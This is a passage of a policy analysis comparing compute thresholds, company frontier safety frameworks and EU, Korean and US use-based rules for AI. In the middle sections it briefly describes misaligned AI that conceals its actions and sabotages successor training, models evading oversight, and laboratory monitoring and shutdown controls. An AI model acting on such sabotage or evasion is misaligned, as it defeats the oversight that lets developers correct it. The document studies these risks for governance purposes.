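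Distillation is a quicker way to stay below the threshold. A developer takes a capable model, the "teacher", and trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. At that rate, a student trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold, could match a model trained from scratch with 9 × 10²⁵.

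It is unclear how the laws count a student model's compute. SB 53 adds up the compute for the original training run and for modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is usually a separate network, so its developer could argue that it is not a modification. The EU's count includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which might cover running the teacher to produce examples but does not obviously cover training the teacher. New York had a clause for distilled models but dropped it.

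The gap depends partly on who distils the model. If a large laboratory distils its own frontier model, the state laws already cover the laboratory, but the student model may need no transparency report because it isn't a frontier model. If a different company distils the model from its public answers, that company may have no duties.

A model can also gain ability after training by doing more work on each answer, such as reasoning at length or producing a hundred attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in a single pass, but only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, if it could make repeated attempts.

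The extra cost offers some protection, since a criminal who wants a million convincing fraud messages may not be able to pay several hundred times more for each. It offers much less protection against someone who needs one correct answer to a question about a virus. The developer also can't know before release how much its customers will spend on each answer, so a threshold that included this compute would lose much of its advantage in timing.

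Pistillo and Villalobos still propose correcting the compute count, by treating a distilled model's compute as up to ten times the measured amount and taking into account the compute used to answer queries. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Each correction makes the count a better measure of capability, but also makes it harder to establish whether a company has crossed the threshold, because two honest engineers could disagree about the corrected figure.

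### David Sacks and the 10²⁵ line

In October 2026 the choice of compute threshold became a political dispute in the United States. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had drafted a federal safety bill that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. In a post on 17 October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

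Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors, so a rule presented as a safety measure could protect the leading companies.

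The argument is right about the frontier. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ now covers models trained with as little as a fifth of that compute. The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to support. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ worldwide, and even its upper bound is 306. Sacks's prediction could still come true after 2028, or sooner if a law also covered every company that adapts a large model.

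The competition argument depends on what the duties are and who is exempt. A revenue floor like California's would exempt most small companies from the heavier duties without moving the compute line. It would not answer the objection that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations poses too little danger to regulate. That objection is about capability, and the compute figure can't settle it, because modern training methods may have made such a model much more capable than Gemini Ultra was.

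Other critics attacked the same draft for being too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected, among other things, that the draft made it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that parts of it could be improved.

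### A first filter that officials can adjust

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these defects because they want the threshold to serve only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and say it needs a mechanism for updating. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to submit a notification and do some testing.

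The reply is convincing for models that the threshold wrongly covers, but less so for a dangerous model below the threshold, which never gets the closer look. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model if it hears about it. The American states have no comparable remedy, but they partly make up for this by requiring less, since a company that is wrongly covered has to publish documents rather than change its product.

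Updating the compute threshold is hard because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But cheaper computing brings in companies with fewer resources, which is a reason to raise it, as is evidence that the models already covered are fairly harmless. Society may also adapt, for example by fixing the software that a hacking model would attack, and an ability that was alarming in 2024 might then need less supervision.

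The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and be supplemented with capability benchmarks. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, although the largest training runs have grown many times larger since the EU adopted it.

California's mechanism for updating its definitions is weaker but more regular. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and the legislature decides whether to act. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. All three favour keeping a compute count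 over replacing it with direct tests of capability.

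## How developers' own safety frameworks decide when safeguards apply

California's compute threshold identifies the developers that must publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer decides most of what its framework contains. The leading companies base theirs on the direct test of capability, which lawmakers found too slow to use as a first filter. The companies describe a dangerous ability, look for evidence that a model has it, and apply certain safeguards if it does. People in the field call this an "if-then" design.

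A riverside town might plan for floods in the same way, agreeing in a dry summer to close the low road once the water reaches a mark on the bridge. Residents can support the plan whether or not they expect a flood, and the road stays open in the meantime. A company can likewise promise strong protection for a model that could help someone build a weapon, without having to provide it while its models are harmless. The weak point is the evidence, because judging whether a model matches a written description is harder than seeing whether water has reached a mark.

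### The current texts

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with first proposing policies of this kind. Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. A table in it pairs each threshold with Anthropic's own plans and with what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks AI is changing too fast. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

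OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

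The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It applies to the models those rules cover, so its scope depends partly on training compute, whereas the scope of the *Preparedness Framework* does not. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

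Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for lesser but still significant risks. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level, it may respond by moving the alert threshold.

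It is reasonable to move a warning threshold that is triggered too early, but the company that decides whether it was too early also wants to release the model. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI treats a poor test score as evidence that can help rule out a dangerous ability, but it does not treat a high score as proof that the model has the ability, because the tests are only proxies for it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, deliberately accepting that safeguards may apply to some models that have not crossed it.

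### One danger in several wordings

All three companies have thresholds for help with biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets the companies' wordings side by side. The table below paraphrases them, but uses Anthropic's later revision. For Google DeepMind, it uses the September 2025 wording that the paper reproduces.

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
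|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production process without people |
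| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None published |

The lower thresholds are similar. Each concerns people who could not succeed without help, and none requires the model to do all the work. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model enables a novice to make, while Google's depends on how much harm would result, which also depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google's if very few people wanted to use it that way.

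A test of how much a model helps also needs a starting point. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, a company measures the total improvement since then. If it instead compared each model with the one before, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability even though no single model gave significantly more help than its predecessor.

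Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, instead began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and worked backwards to the scenarios that could produce them. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would give significant help but not enable the whole scenario, Meta would hold back its release until safeguards had reduced the risk.

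The word "uniquely" makes a model's classification depend on what others have already released. A Meta model that could guide a novice through making a weapon might fall below the company's highest threshold if a rival's free model could do the same. The argument for this is that withholding Meta's model would prevent little harm. But one careless release could lower the standard for every company that uses the same test.

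When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may make a similar comparison by considering what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Anthropic also permits this comparison, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any risk report in which the comparison plays a major role. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to them is small.

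Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how its developer interprets the wording. Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April that "many models already" met this description if it was read literally. It still concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger the company had in mind.

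Anthropic then rewrote the threshold. The new text requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, which is harder than giving significant help, but the weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. The old wording was probably over-inclusive, since a good search engine might significantly help an expert team. Even so, the company applied the rule's purpose rather than its wording before it changed the wording, so an outsider who relied on the published threshold would have predicted the wrong outcome.

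### Reliance, access and monitoring

Anthropic titles its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI systems, those that pursue goals their makers did not intend, depends largely on use. The entry applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act independently and conceal what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that a system could commit sabotage that substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

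Suppose Anthropic uses one model for two jobs. In the first, it drafts product descriptions that an editor checks. In the second, it writes much of the code for training its successor and runs the tests meant to find the successor's faults. The model's abilities are the same in both jobs, but it could plausibly meet this threshold only in the second. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model new permissions.

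This fits the danger well, because sabotage takes opportunity as well as skill. It also lets the company stay below the threshold by restricting what the model can access, which reduces the risk. But reliance grows gradually. If a model writes a tenth of a laboratory's code in January and nine-tenths in December, no release date or training run marks when the laboratory began to rely on it heavily. Anthropic says its risk reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors the models. These reports are more useful for following a gradual change than a single test before release.

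OpenAI also takes use into account, but in a different way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a risk but defines no capability levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release and other product-level measures address many of these risks better than testing the model beforehand. A request for fifty friendly messages about a local election could come from a campaign volunteer or from someone running fifty false accounts. A test can show that the model writes persuasive messages, but only monitoring might reveal that the same customer is sending them under different names.

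Google sets a critical level for manipulation. Early testing and monitoring are compatible, because an early test can show whether monitoring is worth the expense, but monitoring alone cannot justify withholding a model from the public.

Even when a threshold describes only a capability, the safeguards also depend on who will have access to the model. Google considers the scope of a deployment when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

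### Training, internal use and release

A capability threshold determines which models need safeguards, but a framework must also specify when those safeguards have to be in place. OpenAI and Google set different timing for different dangers.

| | Further development | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not required by this rule | Not required by this rule | Safeguards required |
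| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards required | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Google, misuse by people | Security for the model's parameters | Security for the model's parameters | Security and safeguards on use |
| Google, automated AI research | Security for the model's parameters | Also safeguards on use, if the internal use is high-risk | Security and safeguards on use |

Google's distinction follows from who could do the harm. A stranger who wants help with a weapon cannot question an unreleased model, so filters on questions are not needed until release. Security is needed earlier because a thief could steal the model. A model that speeds up AI research, or works against the people supervising it, could cause harm without leaving the company. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at the Critical level, for its hacking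 ability.

Anthropic's rules require it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically meets this test. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

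The rule requires the company to publish an analysis but does not make it wait until then to use the model. If a model started such work on 1 March and Anthropic recognised the greater risk on 15 March, the analysis would be due by 14 April, about six weeks after the work began. It is also debatable whether "fully autonomous" would describe a laboratory that ran thousands of AI researchers around the clock while one employee approved their plan each morning. Still, the rule covers a danger that a test before release would miss, and a company can usually tell what it is using a model for more easily than it can measure the model's capacity for sabotage.

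OpenAI's most recent arrangement depends less on thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage.

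- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests frontier models without an internet connection and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm at this stage.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this stage OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. It also installs the same filters against help with hacking and biological weapons that the public version has.
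- **External deployment.** OpenAI adds further evaluations before release, including outside testing for its most capable models. After release it searches for misuse across accounts, which can reveal patterns that a filter on a single conversation would miss.

Moving a model out of isolation is thus itself a trigger for safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this move as a major change in risk because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. The company also says research can need stricter controls than public use because models at that stage have not finished safety training, researchers may run them in unusually large groups (10,000 agents in one mathematical project), and training involves vast numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

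OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This duty would apply even without evidence of a dangerous ability, which is an advantage if the ability could appear during the run. But it needs another test to decide which runs count as "frontier", and training compute is an obvious candidate.

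SB 53 covers internal use less fully than release. It requires a report on each new frontier model only when the developer makes the model available to others. However, a large developer's framework must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries on internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for risks from evading oversight. The statute's wording is broader because it gives that risk as an example.

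Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the market. A model can count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into one of its own products. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its maker uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to design its next commercial model could argue that this exclusion applies. A regulator could reply that the laboratory could not have built the commercial model without the unreleased one.

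### Twelve policies compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the more detailed ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia and of smaller companies such as Cohere and Magic. Anterola and colleagues summarise METR's counts:

| Element | Policies that have it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
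| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| How often to evaluate | 9 of 12 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 of 12 |

A quarter of the policies therefore did not state the condition that would trigger action, and a third did not say when the company would stop developing a model. The counts predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. They show which subjects a policy covers but not how demanding it is, and METR cautions that each policy takes a distinct approach.

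Anterola and colleagues object that outsiders cannot easily compare the thresholds or check whether a model has crossed one, partly because companies often use private tests. A company can then claim to meet a similar standard to its rivals while applying a weaker one, which pressures the rivals to weaken theirs too. They propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while leaving companies free to be stricter.

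For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a type of computer fraud 1,000 times a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes 2 million dollars of damage. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected harm rises to 60 million, an increase of 40 million. The method then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If restricting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm by three-quarters, the increase is 10 million. With a threshold of 30 million dollars of added harm, the model would need stronger safeguards under public access but not under restricted access.

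This reveals differences between companies, but the result depends on the quality of the estimates. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their hacking calculations as illustrative, and they conclude that nobody can yet defend a minimum threshold for biological weapons. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to check estimates against.

The phrase "significantly help" is also hard to quantify, because making a weapon takes several steps and all of them have to succeed. For example, a novice might have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a step that requires information and a 1 per cent chance at one that requires laboratory skill, for an overall chance of 0.5 per cent. A model that supplied perfect information would raise the overall chance to 1 per cent, whereas one that instead raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 10 per cent would raise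 it to 5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues note that most existing tests concentrate on the earlier steps, where information matters most.

They also found that OpenAI had not yet published evaluations that apply its upper biological threshold. Companies may therefore agree on the wording of the lower threshold without agreeing on what a model would have to do to meet it. The proposal works better for automated AI research, where Anterola and colleagues would base a common threshold on the observed pace of AI progress.

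### From commitments to plans at Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment and instead separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It publishes its goals for security and other safety work in a roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

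Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid.

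The new version of Anthropic's framework adds duties that apply whether or not a model crosses a capability threshold, notably regular risk reports. Anthropic must have an outsider review a report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. If a company would have abandoned its old promise under pressure, an honest account of what it will do is more useful to regulators.

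But a firm commitment makes failures easy to identify. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Readers can check a date without trusting the company's judgement, but they have much less to check when the company offers "a strong argument" that risk is contained. Anterola and colleagues also point out that version 3.0 dropped the policy's entry on hacking. In version 2.2, Anthropic had written that the exact threshold for hacking was not yet clear. It still evaluates hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards, whatever the results.

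Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay developing and deploying models above its automated-research threshold. If it has a significant lead over competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it could still pause in that case and would strongly consider doing so, but the policy does not require it to.

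## The case for judging by use

Compute thresholds and company frameworks mostly classify a model by its abilities, before anyone knows what customers will use it for. Supporters of a use test think the use matters more. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

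The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached, and a real manager could send the same text. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing request would have to make it refuse to write emails.

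Propaganda raises the same difficulty, because even a model that never wrote a falsehood could be very useful to a campaign against vaccines. The campaign can ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false information did.

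If the model lacks context, it makes sense to give duties to the people who have it. A laboratory can't tell whether a customer's email is a genuine reminder or an attempt to deceive, but an employer knows that it is using a model to choose staff. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* adds the opposite case, a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside it is, the worst the system can do is give the wrong label.

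A use test also leaves most research unregulated. A university can train and study a model without taking on safety duties until somebody puts the model to a regulated use. The EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as open-source systems unless they fall under its high-risk, prohibition or transparency rules.

For open models, whose parameters anyone can download, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. In earlier work with colleagues, they judged this risk to be low for automated searches for security flaws but substantial for sexual images made without consent. The judgement on security flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and does not apply to models like the one OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking in September 2026.

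### Harms with no declared purpose

The main objection to judging by use is the argument behind capability tests: criminals and thieves don't declare what they will use a model for, and a laboratory can run risks with a model it never releases. This applies even to the hot-dog system, because a thief would have the model without the restriction that made the product safe, and it could then produce any output.

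Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulating advanced AI ignore the realities of creating it safely. A use test is open to this criticism if the danger begins while the model is still in the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter misuse by putting the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners for phishing, and by requiring companies that host models to monitor and report abuse. This works well against phishing because the scanners already exist, but less well against a new virus, since those defences may take months to prepare.

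On biological weapons, they argue that the information is already online, that the laboratory work is the hard part, and that a model could be guaranteed never to help a terrorist only if it refused all bioengineering questions. That is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it does not show that developers should be allowed to skip testing the model or protecting it from theft. They also want outside testers to give early warning when models become able to automate a complex cyberattack, which requires someone to examine the models' abilities.

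In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Their argument is therefore strongest for harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring, and the EU's use test mostly addresses harms of this kind.

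### The EU route through regulated products

The AI Act's category of high-risk systems is the most detailed use test in force or in preparation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply it. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts, like the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI.

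A system that meets the definition of AI can become high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), runs through existing EU law on products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. It has two conditions, and the system must meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a regulated product, or is a "safety component" of one.
2. Product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale.

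A component can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose. One of the European Commission's examples is a vision system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close. A component can also qualify because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker intended. Software that times a lift's doors may be meant only to keep the lift running efficiently, but a fault could make the doors crush someone's hand. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently qualifies if a fault could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide.

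The Commission excludes software that recommends music in a connected toy. It also excludes a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine, provided that a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. These examples show that the first route is not purely a use test, because it also considers the harm a fault could cause. A provider can't remove that hazard by rewriting the instructions, even though it chooses the purpose it declares.

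The European Parliament and Council tightened the Act's definition of a safety component in the 2026 Digital Omnibus because they worried that it was unclear and would make too many systems high-risk. The new definition excludes software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but still covers software whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The condition about outside assessment relies on older product law to gauge risk. That law generally lets makers certify simple, low-risk products themselves. Some laws also let a maker avoid an outside assessor by following official technical standards. The European Commission's view is that an AI system stays in the high-risk class even if its maker takes this option, because otherwise the maker would be choosing its own risk category. Under the Omnibus, an assessment required only for a reason such as radio interference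 no longer meets the condition.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to every system it classes as high-risk. For cars, aircraft and some other products, the sector's own law governs instead, and the Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The system that stops the factory robot can therefore be classed as high-risk while most of its maker's obligations come from machinery law.

### The listed uses and the intended purpose

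The second route, Article 6(2), relies on the Act's Annex III, which lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if it is intended for one of these uses, such as scoring exams or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

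The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Providers can apply this test before sale because they know what they are selling. But the definition excludes misuse, even misuse the provider could easily foresee.

The European Commission considers that a provider cannot avoid safety duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if the rest of its presentation promotes such a use. For example, a company could not rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms if its website showed a manager using the product to sort CVs. The limits have to be clear and consistent across all the provider's material, which is especially important for products with no single purpose.

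A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person make the final decision. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it can't also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk. A customer who buys a system that isn't high-risk and changes its purpose to one listed as high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

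Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class, despite a listed use, if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates each of them:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging errors, without changing the outcome.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, and does not replace the original judgement without proper human review.
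- It prepares for an assessment, for example by showing a benefits officer the relevant law without analysing the case.

The idea behind the exemption's conditions is that a system meeting any of them does not materially influence the decision. But there is no separate assessment of risk, so a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and a provider whose system meets none can't win an exemption by proving that it is harmless. The exemption is therefore a rule in Schauer's sense, and it can err both by exempting risky systems and by denying exemption to harmless ones.

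A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or a prediction. Assessing the risk of a shipment from its route and contents is not profiling either, because it evaluates goods.

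The profiling rule can apply to the people who make decisions as well as the people they decide about. Suppose an employer uses software to check whether its past hiring followed company policy. If the records are anonymous, the Commission would exempt the software. But if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and becomes high-risk.

The guidelines devote several pages to recruitment, where tools that look alike can end up in different classes.

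| Recruitment tool | Result in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants against a job description | High-risk | Its scores are a main input to the shortlist, even if recruiters can override them |
| Gives applicants risk scores based on work history, finances and online activity | High-risk | It profiles people, so no exemption is available |
| Schedules interviews | Listed use, but exempt | The task is purely logistical |
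| Checks a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register | Listed use, but exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use | The candidate controls it, outside the employer's selection process |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use | It does not recruit or select anyone |

The employer's ranking tool and the candidate's CV-tailoring tool could run on the same model and make the same comparison between a CV and a job description. The ranking tool is high-risk because it can keep someone from getting a job, while the tailoring tool only gives advice to the person who asked for it. A capability test would treat the two alike, so this pair is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

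Other boundaries are less convincing. The Commission exempts software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but not software that searches for candidates and produces a shortlist. If a recruiter types "accountant, five years' experience" into the exempt database and reads only the first ten results, those results work much like a shortlist. The draft rules out exemptions for tools that score or rank, but most search engines have to list their results in some order.

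Splitting a product into pieces would not let the provider avoid safety duties. The Commission would assess a group of connected tools, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. For example, a CV reader, a fact-checker and a summariser might each look procedural but together determine who gets an interview.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so outsiders have less to check.

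### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to move both starting dates.

| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was that companies lacked technical standards showing them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The guidelines were also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on 2 February 2026 and that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

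The delay can exempt some systems even after the starting date, because the rules apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company could start selling a CV-ranking system to private employers in November 2027 and have none of the high-risk duties for it unless the design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

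The postponement also limits what anyone can conclude about the test. The examples in the guidelines are predictions about how officials and courts will apply it, and no provider has yet had to defend a classification under the rules.

### South Korea and the US government

Two other governments use the label "high-impact AI" for categories that resemble the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies the label only if a system is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring or loan decisions, and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A water company's chatbot for billing questions would probably not meet the second condition, even though the company supplies drinking water.

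Korean businesses must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm their assessment. Confirmation removes some of the uncertainty that an EU provider faces when it classifies its own system without knowing whether an authority will disagree. But the process could become slow if many companies ask at once.

The US category of "high-impact" AI applies only to the federal government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including some in law enforcement, health care and federal benefits, but an agency can rebut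 the presumption for a particular use. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. They must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply unless they have a waiver.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The provider | The business, which can ask the minister | The agency using the system |
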